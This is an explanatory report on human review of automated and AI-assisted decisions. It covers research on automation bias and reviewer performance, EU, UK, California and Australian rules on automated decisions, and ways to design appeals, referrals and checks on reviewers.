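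Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their time per answer was still more than ten times what Cigna's doctors reportedly spent per case.

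The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. An office that lets staff approve a decision with one click but asks for a written explanation to change it may therefore get fewer corrections, even if its managers want them.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to judge the machine. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while weakening their ability to do it. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Experiments that last an hour can't measure this loss, and it may go unnoticed in an office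 that still employs people who learned the job before the software arrived.

Reviewers who don't know what to look for may not realise how much they are missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. The reviewers were confident in their checking but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to reveal what might be wrong.

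### Blame for overriding

An official who upholds a false fraud flag can say that she followed the system, but she is responsible for the mistake if she clears a claim that turns out to be fraudulent. Suppose she expects ten times as much trouble for clearing a real fraud as for upholding a false flag. To protect herself, she should uphold every flag unless she is at least 91% sure that it is wrong. In the invented fraud detector example above, 85% of flags were wrong, so she would uphold a typical flag even though she knew it was probably false.

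Few studies measure reviewers' fear of blame directly, so it is hard to say how often that fear affects their decisions. Being answerable for decisions can also make people more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether an employer holds reviewers to account for upholding wrong decisions as well as for overriding right ones. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse arrangement, in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

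### The European Commission's experiment on biased advice

People can also reject good advice from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs of this when it tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024 conference paper).

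The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. One group had no AI, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

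Participants followed the two AIs equally closely. Without any AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The generic AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men.

Yet the participants often didn't follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even advice that people follow only loosely can change who gets a job, as it did for the women in this experiment.

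In interviews, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

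*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct AI advice, an error called algorithm aversion, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that an AI fails to flag.

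### Judges and risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and found no sign that judges rely on them too much. Judges often override them, and one study found that the scores' influence declined over time.

Judges who override a machine's recommendations don't necessarily override the right ones. In the first randomised field trial of risk scores for judges, with 1,891 cases, the judge saw a score in some cases and not in others. When the score was shown, the judge followed its recommendation 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with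 a large language model, would have made them less accurate. The trial covered only one judge, so it provides little evidence about how judges differ.

Another study in the review, by Angelova and colleagues, found that some of the 62 judges it covered did better than the algorithm's recommendations. All the judges had information the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful ones used it well. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

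### Green's survey of oversight policies

Governments began requiring human oversight without much evidence that it worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

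Green argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

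Later court studies support Green's doubts about overrides, since judges' freedom to disagree with an algorithm has not clearly improved their decisions. The studies give less support to the fear that officials will simply obey the machine. Green acknowledges an exception, in which child-protection workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### Child-protection workers who caught a fault

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scored each report from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. For reports with the highest predicted risk of a child entering care, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

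A fault sometimes made the tool misread the records, for example by treating past events as if they had never happened. Some scores were too low and others too high, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes suggest they had good reason. The agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

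Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool placed in the top category and 57% of those it placed there by mistake, so they were somewhat more sceptical of the mistaken ones but still followed the tool in most of them. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates. A similar pattern in fraud detection would hurt people who are wrongly accused, because reviewers can help them only by catching false positives.

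De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the original call, could look up the correct records and had time to do so. They were free to disagree with the tool, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study can't show which of these mattered most, or whether workers who trained with the tool would do as well.

A randomised trial elsewhere in the United States provides stronger evidence that people and software can work well together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports to a child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and they could consult a risk score for a random selection of families. When the score was available, they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

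Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool, by summarising a family's history, let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the trial had no algorithm-only group to confirm this. The trial shows that the algorithm's advice was useful, but it did not measure how many of the algorithm's errors the workers caught.

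### What separates the good results from the bad

The clearest difference between the studies is whether reviewers knew something that the software didn't.

| Study | Reviewers' extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the correct records | Caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Grimon and Mills | Details of the new report and the family's situation | Fewer children in hospital with injuries |
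| Rosbach and colleagues | None | Better on average, but with new errors |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None | Biased advice led to biased choices |
| Ben-Michael and Greiner | Details of the case beyond the score | No improvement in accuracy |

The bail trial shows that extra information isn't enough. The studies differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from the table that information caused the better results. But there is reason to expect it to help, because a benefits officer who sees only the two income figures that triggered a flag has little basis for disagreeing with it. An officer who rings the employer might learn that the claimant stopped work in May.

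Reviewers in all five studies could disagree with the software, so discretion doesn't explain the differences. Reviewers still need that discretion, as Australia's aged care assessors found when they lost their power to override. The effect of time is less clear. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had only minutes for each decision, but several people worked on it together and the tool saved them some searching.

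Feedback to reviewers is the least tested influence on how well they catch mistakes. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used their comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught, but people in that position might stop trying.

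According to a list that Faas and colleagues use in their grading study, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, and motivation. An employer can give her the power by changing a rule, but keeping her motivated for years is harder.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. For example, an official would record whether she thinks a claim is fraudulent before seeing whether the software flagged it. This takes longer than simply agreeing with a flag, and it won't help if she and the software have the same wrong income figure.

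Explanations of a machine's answers have mixed effects on how well reviewers catch its mistakes. They can increase over-reliance on the machine, perhaps because reasons make a wrong answer more convincing. They reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. An official can check a note such as "employer's figure covers April to June, claim covers May and June" in a minute. A list of the factors that raised a risk score may help her understand how the software works without helping her find out whether the score is right.

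The experiments on pathologists and on hiring both showed participants explanations, but they were still drawn towards bad advice. The Allegheny County tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. More encouragingly, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions in an experiment.

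Choosing experienced reviewers helps somewhat. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners did. But even these radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

A better interface can make the work more bearable. When Faas and colleagues let the tutors filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other, the tutors found the task more stimulating and felt less alone. But they were still unsure whether their comments had any effect, because changing the interface could not make the lecturer act on them.

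## What kind of human review does the law require?

Few laws require a person to check every automated decision. The EU generally bans important decisions that no person has really considered, but its exceptions cover many decisions about loans, insurance and benefits. Britain now allows most such decisions if people can have them reviewed afterwards, and a new Californian law covers only discipline and dismissal at work. Whether these rules apply often depends on whether the person who approved a decision did more than sign it.

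### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives refusing an online credit application and recruiting staff without human involvement as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

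Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reviews the debate. If it is a ban, an organisation breaks the law as soon as it makes a decision covered by Article 22 without an exception. If it is a right that people have to invoke, the organisation can carry on until someone objects. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100,000 loans and 1% of the applicants object. A ban protects all 100,000 applicants, while a right to object protects only the 1,000 who use it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a ban.

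One of the three exceptions allows an organisation to make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017 give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and might need software to draw up a shortlist. Under the guidelines, automation isn't necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal in an equally effective and less intrusive way.

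EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Public agencies usually rely on this exception. Kela, for example, uses section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act. The last exception is explicit consent, which is hard to rely on when an applicant who refuses would lose the loan or the job.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't list these rights for decisions authorised by law, so national legislation has to supply the safeguards. An organisation can use sensitive data in these decisions, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

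Article 22 guarantees human intervention as an appeal, so a bank relying on the contract exception needs an employee to look at a refused loan only if the applicant asks. If a person reviews the case before the decision takes effect, Article 22 doesn't apply. An organisation that persuades a court its staff really review each case therefore doesn't need an exception and doesn't owe the applicant the rights in Article 22.

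### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, she might have had no one to ask, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't formally decided anything.

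The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. A bank that refuses 98% of low scorers, whatever else is in their files, is surely drawing strongly on the score, but a bank that reads their payslips and refuses 60% of low scorers has a better argument that it isn't.

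Beyond credit, the ruling may mean that a company selling fraud scores or ratings of job applicants is making decisions under Article 22, even if its customers employ someone to confirm them. It's less clear whether the ruling would cover a model like the Dutch tax administration's, which was used to select people for investigation, because an investigation doesn't necessarily end in a refusal.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this meant the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula would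 not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. But it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two fewer late payments.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't simply refuse to answer. Rijo explains that they must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

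An explanation of this kind, such as "we divided your wages for the quarter by 13", would have shown many of the people Michigan's MiDAS accused where the mistake was. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats the right to contest as Article 22's core remedy, and argues that it requires transparency for this reason.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

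The regulators' 2017 guidelines say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also say that organisations should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

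Dutch judges applied similar criteria to Uber's reviewers in Kraków. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam appeal court ruled for three of the four drivers who had challenged their deactivation. Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The judges expected Uber to prove this, which matters because drivers cannot see what a reviewer in another country looked at.

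The British regulator's draft guidance sets out much the same conditions, along with suitable training. None of these definitions includes a minimum time per case or a measure of how many mistakes a reviewer catches, although a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in a ten-page file in a few seconds. An office could meet every condition on paper even if its reviewers followed most of the machine's wrong suggestions, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did.

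### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many that employers use for recruitment, banks use for credit scoring and public agencies use to decide who gets benefits.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is going wrong, and to interpret its output correctly. They must be free to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article also says that they should remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training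 and authority, and to support them.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but being aware of a bias may not do much to reduce it. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, participants who were warned about the biased AI still followed it as closely as others followed the fair one.

The AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risks, so a supervisor who watches many decisions and can step in may be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

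The AI Act also leaves out much of the software that has caused harm. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers both fixed rules and learned models. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so software that freezes bank accounts may not count as high-risk.

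The EU postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Governments confirmed an agreement with the European Parliament in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

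### The plan to change Article 22

The Commission's package would also change Article 22, though this proposal is still under negotiation. The article currently starts from a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the new wording would instead allow them on certain conditions. An organisation could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. People would keep their rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

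EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents EU governments, dropped the change from its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, restores part of it by again describing Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The draft keeps the looser test for contracts and adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

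The Council announced its agreed position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and Parliament agree.

In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace disputes. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automatic fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though an employee could have detected the fraud.

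They also found that employers would have more grounds to refuse workers' requests for their own data, for example by arguing that a worker only wanted evidence for an employment dispute. This could be the more important change, because usually only the employer's systems record whether a reviewer opened a file, and Uber's drivers used data requests to get information for their claims. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

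### Britain's new rules

Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most fully automated decisions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data.

In return, the Act's safeguards also cover decisions that a law authorises, for which the EU's Article 22 leaves the details to national legislation. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

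An advantage of the British approach is that a bank that wants to automate its refusals has less reason to pretend that someone reviews them. But the approach relies heavily on appeals, which help only the people who make them.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

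This duty is more specific than anything in Article 22, because the reviewer must find evidence, not just have the power to disagree. That evidence could also include information the software lacked. But if a warehouse's scanners wrongly record that a worker was idle, her productivity record will agree with the software's decision because both are based on the same scanner data.

Afterwards, the employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The worker can ask for a description of the data. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to disclose to workers in advance which systems they used, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because he found its notice requirements unfocused.

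Enforcement may be the weakest part of the law. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under it themselves, so they depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up their case. Employers complain that the law is too demanding. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at the employment firm Ogletree Deakins, said that having "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" was unrealistic.

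A separate set of California privacy rules, which Rijo says apply from 1 January 2027, covers automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing and health care, as well as jobs. The rules define human involvement much as European regulators do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

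### Australia's missing framework

Australia still has no general law of this kind, although the government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation to create one and began consulting on it in late 2024.

A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. It doesn't require anyone to review or explain individual decisions. Robodebt's recipients might have learned from such a policy that software was calculating debts, but not that it had averaged their income.

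### A clerk who confirms 500 refusals a day

Suppose a clerk confirms 500 refusals proposed by software in each seven-and-a-half-hour workday. She has at most 54 seconds for each. Her screen shows a name, a score and a button marked "Confirm". She is allowed to open the file and change the result, but last year she did so in 12 of 110,000 cases.

| Law | Where it would apply | Would her approval satisfy it? |
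|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Loans, benefits, jobs and similar decisions in the EU | Probably not, so her employer would need an exception |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 for most of these uses | Unclear, because the Act doesn't require approval of each case |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions in Britain | Probably not, but her employer could still automate most decisions with safeguards |
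| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal only | Not unless she corroborated each output with other evidence |

Her 12 changes don't prove that she was rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would have made the same number if the software had made only 12 mistakes. A regulator would have to ask how often she opened a file, what was in it, and whether anyone had re-examined a sample of the refusals she confirmed. If she opened files in only 20 of the 110,000 cases, she can't have considered all the relevant data in the rest.

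Suppose a bank in the EU employs a clerk to confirm loan refusals, and a court finds that the bank's decisions are solely automated. The bank could remove the clerk and argue that automation is necessary for its contracts, but it would then have to offer every refused applicant human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Or it could keep human review and have clerks examine each application properly. At 15 minutes per application, one clerk could examine 30 a day, so the bank would need 17 clerks to handle 500 a day.

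Under the AI Act, the software's developer may have met its obligations by giving the reviewer a clear screen and a working override. The bank would face more legal risk because it must give her the support she needs to oversee the system. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time, so it doesn't settle whether 54 seconds is too little.

California's law wouldn't cover loans. If the 500 cases were disciplinary warnings instead, 54 seconds would be too short for the reviewer to interview witnesses, though she might have time to glance at a personnel record. If the state found out about the violations and counted each warning separately, the penalties could reach $250,000 a day.

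### Do these laws encourage rubber-stamping?

Critics argue that rules against fully automated decisions give organisations a reason to hire people like this clerk. Ben Wagner warned in 2019 that such rules do not apply once a person is rubber-stamping the output. In the same year, Madeleine Clare Elish called the human in an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because that person takes the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. If the clerk confirms a wrong refusal, her name is on the file. Green makes a similar objection to human oversight policies.

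The applicant may also be worse off than with no clerk, because as long as the bank can say that a person made the decision, it doesn't have to offer the rights that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions.

Supervisors' formal power to override an automated system may tell us little about whether they actually review its decisions. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in a 2018 letter that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time workers at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon later denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles doesn't report how often they did, so we can't tell whether they were a real check.

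Wagner's warning no longer describes the law well, at least in Europe. Regulators had already said in 2017 that token reviewers don't count. The Amsterdam court then asked what Uber's reviewers knew and could change, and after SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as the automated decision when a bank employee follows it. The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber, which is under appeal, also rests on a finding about what people actually did.

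The reply is convincing about what the law says, but less convincing about how often it is enforced. The case against Uber took six years, and how a reviewer actually works usually becomes known only when workers, journalists or regulators obtain internal records. Most organisations that employ a clerk like this one have probably never had to show anyone those records.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, which will be a broader test because national regulators will examine the same issue in their own countries. The regulators could ask each employer how many of the software's rejections its recruiters reviewed, how long they spent on them and how many they reversed.

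## How should review and appeal be designed?

Few organisations can examine every automated decision carefully, and many decisions don't need it. In a 1976 case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure a government decision requires. Designers of automated systems can use the same test to decide which cases a person should review and when.

### The balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*

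The US government stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after officials reviewed his file. Eldridge argued that he had a right to a hearing first, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the probable value of a further safeguard, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

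In *Mathews v. Eldridge, 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because a recipient who later won would get full back pay. In 1970 it had required a hearing before the government cut off people on welfare, who often have nothing else to live on. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Eldridge*, pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost its home and furniture.

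The test isn't a formula, but a calculation shows how its parts fit together. Write *e* for the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* for the share of those that a safeguard corrects, *H* for the average harm of a wrong decision and *k* for the cost of the safeguard per case. If the safeguard doesn't spoil any right decisions, it prevents more harm than it costs when

*ecH* > *k*.

Suppose 5% of an agency's decisions to stop a benefit are wrong, and each mistake costs the claimant €1,000 in late fees, debt and hardship. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the mistakes prevents an average of €40 of harm per file, and the 15 minutes she spends on each file costs about €7. The review is worth having, but it prevents no harm if she approves files without reading them.

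For a spam filter, a spam folder that users can search works better than human review and costs almost nothing. Suppose 0.5% of the messages the filter hides are legitimate, and losing one costs the recipient €1. A reviewer who corrected 80% of these mistakes would prevent 0.4 cents of harm per message reviewed, while ten seconds of her time would cost about 8 cents. She would also have to read other people's mail. But if the filter starts blocking every email from a small company, the harm could run to thousands of euros, and the company needs a person it can contact.

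The hardest number to find is usually *e*, because many agencies have never measured it. In Eldridge's case, the two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. An average for *H* can also mislead, because a missed payment that inconveniences one family may lead to eviction for another.

### Reasons a person can answer

A letter saying "our records show a discrepancy in your income" gives the claimant nothing specific to dispute. A better letter would say that her employer reported $5,000 for April to June, that the agency divided this by 13 weeks, and that it therefore believes she earned $385 in a week when she reported nothing. It would then ask for her last day of work or a payslip. She could see the mistake at once and know what evidence could correct it.

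The letter also has to reach her, so the agency shouldn't send it only to an online account she stopped using when her benefits ended. The letter should include a phone number for someone who can open her file.

Detailed reasons for a decision can help dishonest people avoid detection. An agency can reduce that risk by telling each person the facts it relied on in their case while keeping its general thresholds secret. Similarly, a bank could tell a customer which payment looked suspicious without publishing the amount that triggers a check.

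### Whether the decision takes effect during an appeal

Suppose a benefit is worth €800 a month and an appeal takes four months. If the agency keeps paying during the appeal and the claimant loses, she may owe €3,200 that it never recovers. If it stops paying and she wins, she gets the €3,200 too late to pay her rent on time. The agency can usually bear losing the money more easily than she can bear waiting for it, which is a good reason to keep paying.

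The main objection to continuing payments during an appeal is that it gives everyone a reason to appeal, including people with no case, and the longer queue delays the others. A reasonable compromise is to keep paying until a person has properly examined the file, and to set a short deadline for that review. The agency could then stop the payments if the reviewer agrees with the software, and pay the claimant what she missed if she wins a later appeal.

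Banks often can't wait for an employee to review a suspicious transfer, because stolen money may be gone within minutes. They can freeze the transfer first and have an employee review it within hours. Meanwhile, they could let the customer spend enough to cover food and rent.

### A reviewer who can find the mistake and correct it

A reviewer should not be the person who approved the original decision, and she should not have a savings target. She also needs information that the software didn't have, such as an employer's answer or the claimant's own account. Without it, she is likely to repeat the mistake, as the second Cigna doctor did over the vitamin D test.

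Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. An appeal reviewer therefore needs the power to replace a wrong result with the right one. Reviewers of Australia's aged care classifications lack this power, because they can only order another assessment and run the same algorithm again.

Reviewers with this power can also decide similar cases differently. If two reviewers often disagree about the same files, the agency probably needs a clearer rule or better training, and forcing them to agree with the software would hide the problem.

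### Deadlines for the agency

Michigan's system found fraud by default if people missed a ten-day deadline. When an agency misses its own deadline for deciding an appeal, the default should favor the claimant, and she should get her money at least until the agency decides. The agency can do more than she can to prevent the delay, because it holds the records and chooses how many staff to employ.

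Deadlines for appeals don't help without enough reviewers to meet them. Suppose 1,000 appeals arrive each week and the staff can handle 900. After a year, 5,200 people are waiting, and clearing the backlog would take nearly six weeks even if no new appeals arrived. If managers respond by demanding faster decisions, reviewers may start approving the system's decisions without properly checking them.

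### Reviewing cases that nobody appeals

The law professor Aziz Huq argues in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (Psyche) that income and social status will probably influence who appeals. If so, a system that relies on appeals will correct more mistakes for people who are already advantaged.

Automatic referral avoids this by sending certain cases to a reviewer whether or not anyone complains. An agency might refer cases in which two databases disagree, the claimant hasn't replied, the record is incomplete, or the loss would be unusually large.

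In the earlier example, 10,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong, and appeals corrected only 450. Suppose the agency automatically refers 10,000 of the denials to reviewers, and 4,000 of those are wrong. If the reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, they would correct 3,200, about seven times as many as appeals did.

The referral rules still miss 6,000 wrong denials. Designers can only write rules for problems they expect, so the agency also needs to review a random sample of the remaining cases to find problems they didn't expect.

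### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Managers can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by adding invented files with known wrong answers to the reviewers' normal work. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each file handles 140 in a 35-hour week. Two planted files a week would take less than 2% of her time, and she would see about 90 in a working year. If she caught 54 of them, her catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%.

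Some of the planted files should contain correct decisions. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing every decision. The files must also look enough like real ones that she can't tell them apart, and the software must never send a real letter or payment because of a planted file.

Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors in invented files, even if they don't know which files are invented. Prompt feedback on these files could help them learn, and seeing mistakes more often might keep them alert when real ones are rare. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the instructions or the time limit than the reviewers themselves.

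### Finding everyone affected by the same fault

When a reviewer reverses a decision, someone should ask whether the cause of the error could have affected other people. A mistyped date may affect only one claimant, but a rule that divides a quarter's wages by 13 could have affected anyone whose work was irregular.

When a faulty rule affects multiple cases, the agency should stop using it, search its records for every decision that relied on it, and suspend any debt collection in those cases. It should then correct the decisions without waiting for people to apply. Michigan's judges had no power to order such a search.
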